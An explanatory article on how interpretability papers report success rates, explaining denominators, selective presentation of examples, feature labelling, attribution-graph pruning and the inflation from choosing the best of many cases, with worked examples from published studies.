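# Success Rates and Selective Examples in Interpretability Papers

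## What is a success rate in interpretability, and what does a single example prove?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal activity of neural networks to try to explain how they arrive at their outputs. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and produce new text one token at a time. Engineers design a model's training, but they do not write the procedures the trained model uses, and they almost never know what those procedures are.

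Interpretability papers usually present their findings through worked examples, such as a few internal components with a clear meaning or a diagram of the steps that led a model to one answer. Many papers don't report how many other cases the researchers tried or how many of those made sense. This raises the questions of how often the methods work and whether the choice of examples misleads readers, and perhaps the researchers too, about how much anyone understands.

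### Why researchers look inside

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that researchers would like to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, change the internal mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, and predict how a model will act in untested situations. Observing models from the outside already helps a great deal with these aims. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations credit such observation with much of what the field knows. They add that it can't easily settle some questions, such as whether a model plans ahead or only produces text that looks planned.

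Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. Both would produce the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

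Sharkey and colleagues divide interpreting a network into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. An attempt can fail at any step, which is one reason "the method worked" can mean several things.

### Features, dictionaries and dashboards

A single artificial neuron in a network typically responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the model that they try to match to concepts, such as "Texas" or "the next word is a capital city".

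To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network on the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder represents the activity at one point in the model using a few features from a very large set, then tries to reconstruct the original activity from them. A transcoder instead learns to imitate what the model's MLP layers do with their input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). MLP layers process information at each token position, while attention layers carry information between positions. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

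Researchers don't give the second network a list of concepts to find, so its features start without names. To name a feature, a researcher opens its feature dashboard, a page that shows the texts it fires on and the output tokens it promotes. A feature that fires on mentions of Texas is labeled "Texas", but such a label can be imprecise. One of the Texas features in the Dallas study fires on text about law and government in the state, and Lindsey and colleagues note that this aspect hardly matters for the question about Dallas.

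Researchers often use a language model to label features, because there can be millions of them, too many to label by hand. An automated interpretability score then measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its written description. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used one version of this method to score descriptions of whole groups of features. They gave a language model ten texts and asked it to pick out the five that activate a member of the group. Groups made by human annotators scored 81.8%. That score should be compared with chance, since guessing alone would score 50%, which is more than half of it.

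### From features to a graph

Researchers use features to describe what a model may be representing. To see how one feature leads to another, they build a replacement model, which is the original model with its MLP layers swapped for transcoder features. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured how often the replacement for a small 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original. Their largest version did so on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

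For any one prompt, researchers account for the remaining gap by adding error nodes, which represent all the activity the features did not reconstruct. The totals then match the original exactly. However, an error node cannot be interpreted, and tracing stops there because no arrows lead into it.

The product is an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt of which features influenced which others and the output. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. The strength of the arrow from a source s to a target t is

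A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how strongly the source fires on this prompt and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection between the two. Because Ameisen and colleagues hold the model's attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the prompt, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. The same simplification leaves a blind spot: the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why attention moved it.

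A raw graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning with the default settings cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then manually merges nodes that seem to play the same role into a supernode. In the Dallas example, features for different facets of Texas become one box marked "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours. The diagram in a paper is therefore the result of a long series of reductions, several of which depend on a person's judgement.

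### What the Dallas example establishes

The simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". A parallel path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". Direct arrows also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, the shortcut a memorised association would produce. On this reading, the model uses two-step recall and the shortcut at the same time.

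All of that describes the replacement model. To test whether it holds for Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings, then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they put the "California" features from that graph into the Dallas prompt and suppressed "Texas", the model answered "Sacramento".

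The swap is the strongest part of the evidence because we would not expect a model that relied only on the shortcut to answer "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas. Some agreement between the graph and the intervention is automatic. The technique holds activity in the earlier layers at the altered values, which guarantees that features there respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output.

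This supports an existence claim, the claim that a mechanism operates in at least one case. Failures on other prompts do not weaken such a claim. If the team had tried a thousand other questions and understood none of them, the "Texas" step would still be part of how the model answers this one. An existence claim needs a rival explanation that the test could have supported, a prediction made before the test, and an intervention in the original model whose result the rival cannot easily explain.

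However, the number of attempts within the single case does matter. In their example of a model completing an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each supernode, the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect on the answer. Choosing the range this way tends to make the effect look bigger than an arbitrary range would, but it is much less likely to produce a specific and correct new answer. An outcome like "Sacramento" is therefore safer evidence than the size of a drop in probability.

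### From one case to many

A prevalence claim is about how often a mechanism operates or how often a method works. Lindsey and colleagues mostly keep existence claims separate from prevalence claims. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and say that they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee them. Yet they also write in their introduction that the model "routinely" uses several intermediate steps internally, which is a claim about frequency. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the post that presented the work to a general audience, makes a broader claim from the same experiment. It uses the Dallas example to illustrate what happens when Claude gets "a question requiring multi-step reasoning", and it describes the model as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", without mentioning the shortcut path.

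Repeating the example in another model can show that the mechanism exists there too, but not how often either model uses it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, also activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features on a reworded Dallas prompt, again with shortcuts alongside, so the mechanism is not unique to Claude. They also describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". Each graph shows how a model handled one input, and even a detailed graph doesn't show how the model will handle the next. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses the separate problem of when we should expect a finding in one model to hold in another.

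Patel and colleagues provide the evidence a prevalence claim needs, at least for questions like the one about Dallas. They wrote 100 such questions, 50 that pass through a US state and 50 through a country, traced every one in Gemma-2-2B, and had a language model group the features. It found a supernode for the intermediate place in 97 cases. The researchers checked the other three by hand. In two, the features were present but the language model had not grouped them, and in one, the pruned graph contained none. The success rate is therefore 97% for the automatic grouping, while 99% of the graphs contain the intermediate step. Suppressing the recovered supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it, including on questions that Gemma got wrong. These results don't measure how strong the two-step path is relative to the shortcut.

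The figure also applies only to questions about capitals, and success rates can vary widely between types of question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA-2 models on 45,595 two-step prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It first checked whether describing Stevie Wonder indirectly raises the model's internal recall of him, compared with a prompt that does not point to him. It then checked whether strengthening that recall brings the answer closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder directly. Both checks were positive in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance if each is positive half the time. For up to 23% of the question types, both were positive in more than 80% of cases. A paper that drew its examples only from those types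 could describe each example correctly and still greatly overstate the average success rate.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) reports an even lower result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.1% at combining two facts without writing down the intermediate one, even with an explicit hint to use it. This score is based on the model's answers, whereas the other two studies looked at internal activity. The 97%, 40% and 6.1% come from different models, questions and tests, so they do not contradict one another, and none of them can be taken as the general frequency of two-step reasoning in language models.

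### What the rate divides by

A success rate is the number of cases with a usable explanation divided by the number of cases in a stated set, the denominator. Both the set and "usable" need to be defined. An explanation is usable if it meets a stated standard, and standards differ widely. Sharkey and colleagues take understanding a network's decisions to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. A far easier standard is that a researcher feels they have learned something from a graph.

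The denominators in common use are these:

- All features learned. This counts everything in the trained dictionary, including dead features, which never activate.
- Features that ever fire. Leaving out the dead features can only raise the rate, though nobody has explained one feature more. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that one training technique against dead features can keep some alive that contribute nothing meaningful, so this set may contain padding as well.
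- Prompts tried. For someone thinking of using circuit tracing this is usually the relevant set, since it includes the attempts that led nowhere.
- Prompts for which a graph could be built. Software will draw some graph for almost any short prompt, so in practice the phrase tends to mean a graph that a person could read. Prompts on which error nodes block the important paths drop out.
- Cases that passed an intervention test. These serve for narrower questions, such as how many confirmed two-step circuits have a shortcut running beside them. More often they are the successes being counted.

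An invented example shows how much the choice can change the result. Suppose a team tries 200 prompts. It gets a readable graph for 120 of them and judges 50 of those graphs insightful. It tests all 50 by intervention, confirms 30, and prints 10 of the 30 in its paper. Every line in the following table is true of that study.

| Reported result | Cases counted (invented) | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
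| 25% | 50 insightful of 200 tried | How often does an attempt give the team what it considers an insight? |
| 42% | 50 insightful of 120 readable | Once a graph is readable, how often does it give an insight? |
| 15% | 30 confirmed of 200 tried | How often does an attempt end in an explanation that passed a test? |
| 60% | 30 confirmed of 50 insightful | How far can one trust an insight that nobody has tested yet? |
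| "All ten examples worked" | 10 confirmed of 10 printed | Did the printed cases pass their tests? |

If a paper gives a percentage without its denominator, readers cannot tell which of these lines it refers to. The team could also report 25% by dividing its 30 confirmed cases by the 120 readable graphs, or 60% by dividing the 120 readable graphs by the 200 prompts.

A paper can publish all its counts and still not give a success rate. In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had a language model rate the graphs for interest, looked at 10 themselves and found 2 interesting. The model's ratings had already favoured those 10 graphs, so 2 in 10 is not the rate for all 1,000. A rate of 2 in 1,000 would assume that none of the 990 unreviewed graphs was interesting, which Patel and colleagues do not claim.

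The last line of the table differs from the others because the team picked the ten cases after seeing how they came out. If it had drawn ten prompts at random and confirmed all ten, a reader could infer that the true rate was probably above 74%, because at that rate ten successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. Ten cases picked from the successes don't support that inference, because they would look the same whether 10 of the 200 prompts had worked or all 200.

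Selective presentation means showing cases because they are clear or striking, and it becomes cherry-picking when authors do not disclose the choice. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that cherry-picked results do not demonstrate that anyone understands a neuron. Lindsey and colleagues disclose their selection, describing their examples as success cases and as "undoubtedly a biased sample". They report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

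## How do striking examples come to be chosen?

Researchers make several choices in producing a published example, and each hides something from the reader, often for a good reason. Picking the successful prompts is only one of them. Researchers first choose a behaviour to study and a prompt that shows it. They also choose which features to present and which texts to illustrate them with. In circuit tracing, they decide how far to prune the graph, which nodes to merge and how to intervene. Finally, they choose which results to publish.

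### The behaviour and the prompt

Teams tend to study behaviours that their tools can explain. Attribution graphs do not explain attention, so Ameisen and colleagues focused on behaviours where attention is not the interesting part. They write that in many other cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they include some of the failures. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that fires after "(b)", but it omits how the model knew that 1945 was correct. In another, the model refuses a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace the refusal to its source. A reader who saw only the successful case studies would learn that the method works on factual recall and arithmetic, but would have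 no reason to suspect that it can fail on multiple-choice questions.

Researchers can also choose wording that suits the model. Ameisen and colleagues started their two-digit addition problems with "calc:" because the small research model does much better with that prefix. They then took their main addition example from Claude 3.5 Haiku because its patterns were clearer. The prompts they used to develop the method include "The opposite of 'hot' is" and "Mexico:peso :: Europe:". They also print a random sample from their evaluation set, which looks quite different. One item is a fragment of technical prose ending in "the optical fiber 104 is optically", where the next word is "coupled". Readers who see only the tidy prompts don't learn how well the method works on ordinary text.

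Sometimes a behaviour appears on only some of the prompts that might show it. In their study of rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues show that features for "rabbit" activate in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it writes the line that ends in that word. They found such planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, so the couplet in the paper necessarily comes from that half.

### The feature

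In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which nearly 12 million fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The paper's discussion of whether features are interpretable opens with four that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. The first two come from the largest autoencoder and the other two from the smallest, which had about one million features.

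Templeton and colleagues say they chose their four example features for their "straightforward interpretations", because this makes automated scoring more reliable. They add that the four are not meant to represent all features, and that at this point they aim only to show that interpretable features exist. They examine a random sample separately.

Nobody can read 12 million dashboards, so researchers usually search for features by running text about a concept through the model and looking at which features fire. Lindsey and colleagues found their "California" features this way, by tracing a prompt about Oakland. This kind of search finds features for concepts that people already have in mind, and rarely finds one that fires on an odd mixture of things, because nobody would think to write a prompt for it. The choice of layer can have a similar effect. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle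 of the model partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there.

### The texts on the dashboard

The simplest way to illustrate a feature is to show the texts on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues draw their printed examples from the top 20. If these all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, it seems natural to call the feature "Golden Gate Bridge".

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how far such lists can be trusted. BERT is an older language model from Google, and the version they used represents a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron in its final layer. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. For each neuron they studied, and for random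 directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), they took the ten sentences from a given source with the highest activation. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten. Some sets contained ten random sentences, and the annotators did not know which.

Neuron 221's top sentences differed by source. Those from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from the question-answering dataset described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. An annotator who had seen only one source could have named the neuron confidently, but the name would not have fit the top sentences from the other two.

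Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons and unlikely to represent any one concept. A coherent list of top texts is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning.

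Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Second, each source occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so those neighbours are of a different kind in each source. Third, people see patterns that may not be there. The average number of patterns found per direction ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across annotators.

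The study covered only 25 neurons and 33 random directions in one model. It also predates sparse autoencoders for language models, which researchers train to separate the concepts that single neurons mix. We therefore can't assume that a typical feature has 2.5 meanings. The problem with the test still applies, since a list of top texts from one source can look convincing even when the label is wrong.

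### Looking at the whole range

A better check is to look at weak activations as well as strong ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences from each source into five groups, from a neuron's lowest activations to its highest, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. If a neuron tracks a concept, related words should become steadily more or less frequent across the groups. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady change, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four sources, though almost none would by chance. Some neurons therefore have a stable relation to certain words, but most relations found in one source do not hold in all four.

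Ameisen and colleagues apply the same idea in their dashboards, which show the texts that activate a feature most, then examples at intervals down to zero, so a reader can see where the label stops fitting. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues report that nearly all of the strongest activations are on references to the bridge, and that weaker ones include references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. They had a language model rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 activations, and the texts with strong activations all matched it well.

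The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name gives "a false sense of security", because the feature mostly fires on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the ratings if strong activations are a small share of the total. A commenter on the post argues that the weak activations matter for circuits. For example, another feature might combine the Golden Gate signal with a signal for positive sentiment. Someone who understood only the strong activations could not explain that feature when the Golden Gate signal was weak.

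How the examples are spread across activation strengths also matters. Examples at evenly spaced strengths show what a feature responds to at each level, while a random sample of all its activations shows what it usually responds to. If most of a feature's activations are weak, it could look good in the evenly spaced examples and poor in the random sample. Templeton and colleagues also provide a random sample, but readers have to click on the feature's number to see it.

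Even a varied set of examples can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels for arithmetic features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when working from text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as "the sum ends in 5" when it detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Most concepts have no complete list of cases to check against, so such errors would be harder to find elsewhere.

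### What pruning removes

Pruning an attribution graph follows a fixed rule. Software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of this threshold on one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph.

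| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning a graph from 236 nodes to 55 removes more than three quarters of them and lowers completeness by 0.17, which is a good trade for anyone who has to read the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they set them by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs manageable. A path through a few strong features will survive pruning, but a mechanism spread over hundreds of weak ones may disappear and leave no trace in the graph.

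Judgement can also enter at this stage. Lindsey and colleagues pruned the graphs in their case studies further, and tagged nodes of interest so that they would not be removed. This makes the graphs easier to explore, but whether a node stays no longer depends only on its measured influence.

Some parts of a mechanism are missing from a graph even before pruning, because the graph shows only active features by default. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a famous person partly because other features have switched off its "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues describe finding the switched-off features by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Someone who read only the Jordan graph would see no sign that anything was missing.

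### What merging hides

Ameisen and colleagues merge nodes into supernodes by grouping features that share a property relevant to the claim they are making. None of the automated methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed, and they call the process "inherently somewhat subjective".

A supernode's label can hide differences among the features grouped under it. In a graph explaining how the small model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the supernode for Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Diagrams of these prompts could all contain a box marked "say 'during'", each made up of different features. A reader might think one mechanism produced all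 twelve completions, and could not check this from the diagrams.

The simplified diagram usually leaves out more nodes than pruning did. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that register that a prompt is a maths problem. A low score might therefore reflect only these omissions. But without a score, readers can't tell whether a diagram covers most of the computation or a small part of it.

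Simplified graphs can be scored. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a method that groups features by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two circuits about capital cities, the resulting graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 on the replacement score, a stricter measure that rewards complete explanations. This is a small test on a popular topic in the field, but it shows that authors could report such figures alongside their diagrams.

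### Which intervention to report

Researchers who test a graph by intervening in the original model have to choose where to intervene and how strongly. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect, as they did in the acronym example.

Researchers have a sound technical reason to search across layers for an intervention's largest effect. In the acronym example, the features that carry the effect of "Analytics" to the output are in layer 13 and later. An intervention that extends over those layers also holds these features fixed, so they cannot respond, and its effect shrinks even if the proposed mechanism is correct. A badly chosen layer could therefore make a true explanation look false. Ameisen and colleagues plot the effect across layers for these features, which gives readers more information than the maximum alone would.

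The researchers describe their choice of strength as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Setting a feature to zero often does too little to change the model's answer, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they add a feature that was absent from the prompt, they often use a value well above its typical activation. One supernode in the acronym example had only a minor effect at a strength of −1 and a visible one at −5. They suspect larger changes are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Another possible explanation is that a large enough change can alter an answer even if the mechanism doesn't work as described. Results at several strengths, unlike a single successful result, help distinguish between these explanations.

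Showing more than one intervention also guards against being misled by a result that fits the explanation by coincidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the last digit expected from adding 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. If they had printed only the first result, their account of the arithmetic would have looked more exact than it is.

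### Which results reach the public

By the time a team writes its paper, it knows which cases were interesting. Lindsey and colleagues say they mostly focus on circuits responsible for the "crux" of a behaviour and leave out the routine ones. They think their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed in advance, but they call this judgement subjective and note that they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison. Preregistration means recording predictions and planned analyses before seeing the results. Without such a record, readers can't tell which predictions failed or which analyses the team dropped.

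Selection can continue after a paper is finished. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a post for a general audience, Anthropic says it found "millions of concepts" inside Claude 3 Sonnet and describes how turning up one of them, the Golden Gate Bridge, makes Claude's responses begin to focus on the bridge. This shows that one feature can steer the model in a way that fits its label, but not how many of the others would do the same.

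### What picking the best does to a score

Even an honest measurement becomes misleading when it belongs to the best of many cases. Suppose a team scores 1,000 features for how well their descriptions predict their activity. The numbers here are invented. The scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and they follow a normal distribution. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

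0.30 + 3.24 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79.

The team prints this feature. Nothing about the score is false, but it is more than twice the average.

Part of the score is also luck. If the team tests each description on only a few texts, the result depends on which texts it happened to use. Suppose that half the variance in the scores comes from this kind of noise and half from real differences between features. The true value of a feature is then expected to lie only half as far from the mean as its score does:

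0.30 + 0.5 × (0.79 − 0.30) ≈ 0.54.

If the team scored the same feature again on fresh texts, it should expect a score of about 0.54. The feature ranked first partly because it is good and partly because noise raised its score. It is probably not the best of the 1,000, since the highest true value among them would be about 0.64 on average.

The size of the effect depends on how many features the team searched:

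| Features searched (invented example) | Expected best score | Expected true value of that feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Printing several examples does not solve the problem. The ten highest-scoring features of the 1,000 would have an average score of about 0.70 and an average true value of about 0.50. They would look like ten independent confirmations that the method works well, though the typical feature is at 0.30.

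The drop from 0.79 to 0.54 and the gap between 0.54 and 0.30 have different remedies. Testing the chosen feature on new data corrects for the first, because the lucky noise will not repeat. It doesn't correct for the second, because the feature really is better than average, and readers can learn that only from the other features' scores.

The same arithmetic applies to the choice of layer. If 17 layers were equally effective and differed only by independent noise, the largest measured effect would still lie about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the actual exaggeration would probably be smaller.

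### Selection with and without intent

Some selection is deliberate, and authors may disclose it, as Templeton and colleagues did, or hide it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of cherry-picking for a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. In the paper's example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that she needed a higher income and more years of work, or that the model would have accepted her if she had been a man. The bank says that it prefers explanations with fewer changes, yet it gives her the first explanation, which has two changes, instead of the second, which has one.

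In one study, an explanation counts as cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the provider's own criterion. An outsider can rarely prove this, because there are often many valid explanations and the provider can look through them before announcing a criterion that favours the one it wants. In the study's experiments, ordinary variation between explanations often exceeded the effect of cherry-picking on standard quality measures. The study does not cover features or attribution graphs, but these offer similar freedom. A researcher could look at the results before deciding whether to call an example the clearest, the most surprising or the most relevant to safety.

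Much of this selection requires no intent to favor striking examples. A dashboard sorted by activation puts the clearest texts at the top, a pruning rule drops weak contributions, and a search that starts from familiar concepts finds familiar ones. Time pressure could have the same effect. Lindsey and colleagues say that key mechanisms can "pop out" of a graph in under ten minutes for a trained eye, and researchers might naturally spend longer on such a graph than on one that stays confusing.

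The calculation for the best of 1,000 is the same whether or not the team meant to impress anyone. Authors acting in good faith are more likely to disclose that they chose an example, but readers also need to know how many cases the team looked at to correct for that choice. A team that kept no list of the graphs it abandoned cannot supply that number afterwards.

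## How many features are interpretable when they are not hand-picked?

A trained dictionary has a fixed number of features, so researchers can score all of them or a random sample, even when a team kept no notes on which ones it looked at. The sample can be small. If half of all features had a usable explanation, a random sample of 200 would give a rate within about 7 percentage points of the true one 95% of the time, even for a dictionary of millions. Explaining features has also become cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own method, compared with about $200,000 with earlier ones.

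In published results, the share of neurons with a high-scoring explanation is as low as about 0.3%, while the average score for features is as high as 0.90. Neurons seem harder to interpret than features, but the two figures also use different denominators and standards.

### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read texts on which the neuron fired strongly and wrote a short description, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" (an example given by The Decoder, a technology news site). GPT-4 then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token in a set of texts. Each description's score measures how closely these predictions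 match the neuron's real activity.

Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority of explanations score poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons are "not very interesting".

A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, or that GPT-4 failed to find one that exists. Evidence suggests that GPT-4 sometimes failed. Its explanations were worse than those written by humans, and the researchers found many interesting neurons that it could not explain well. Scores also rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neuron responded to them. The 0.3% is therefore the share of neurons that GPT-4 could explain to this standard in 2023, and a better explainer may be able to explain more.

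### Blinded ratings of random features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. They examined a few features in detail, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. They called these features "cherry-picked" and then asked how interpretable the rest were.

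Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed a hypothesis about each one and scored it out of 14, with up to 3 points for his confidence, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit the hypothesis, 3 for how well the promoted output tokens fit it, and 3 for how specific it was. Looking only at the texts with the strongest activations can make almost anything seem coherent, so the team divided each activation range into 11 intervals and scored samples from across the range.

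Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, and the median neuron scored 0, which means he could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 "quite interpretable", though they call this threshold very subjective, and at least half of the feature intervals passed it.

This is good evidence that the typical feature of this model is easier to interpret than the typical neuron, but it can't be converted into a percentage of interpretable features because the team counted intervals, and one feature can pass at strong activations and fail at weak ones. Intervals with stronger activations fit the hypotheses better. One person gave all the ratings, so we don't know how much another rater would have agreed.

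Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus write and test explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. They report the distributions of scores but not the share of features that scored above a threshold.

Neurons can be useful for interpretation even when they score low individually. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. On questions like the one about Dallas, they found small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as mapping a city to its state. A neuron that makes no sense alone could still have a clear role in a set, which a rate based on single neurons would not show.

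### How a language model scores a description

Many recent studies follow *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), whose framework uses language models to write and test explanations on a large scale. A common version of the test asks only whether a feature fires on a text, not how strongly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to Gemma-2-2B as follows:

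1. They drew 200 features at random from each sparse autoencoder, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the texts on which it fires most strongly.
3. GPT-4o-mini read these texts and wrote a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
4. They assembled 100 test texts. The feature fires at varying strengths on 50 of them and is silent on the other 50, which are random.
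5. A separate GPT-4o-mini model used the description to predict whether the feature fires on each test text.
6. The score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the same definition for SAEBench, a widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders. In symbols,

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ],

where M is the number of test texts, yₘ is 1 if the feature fires on text m and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the prediction. The bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

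When the feature fires on half the texts, guessing scores 0.5 on average, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. Even a poor description can score 0.7. Suppose a description leads to no false alarms but covers only 20 of the 50 texts on which the feature fires, missing 60% of them. The judge gets the 20 covered texts right, along with all 50 on which the feature doesn't fire, for a score of 70 out of 100, or 0.7.

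An average score alone is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't show how many features met any particular standard. An average of 0.90 could mean that every feature scores 0.90, or that 80% of features have perfect descriptions and the other 20% have descriptions no better than guessing (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9).

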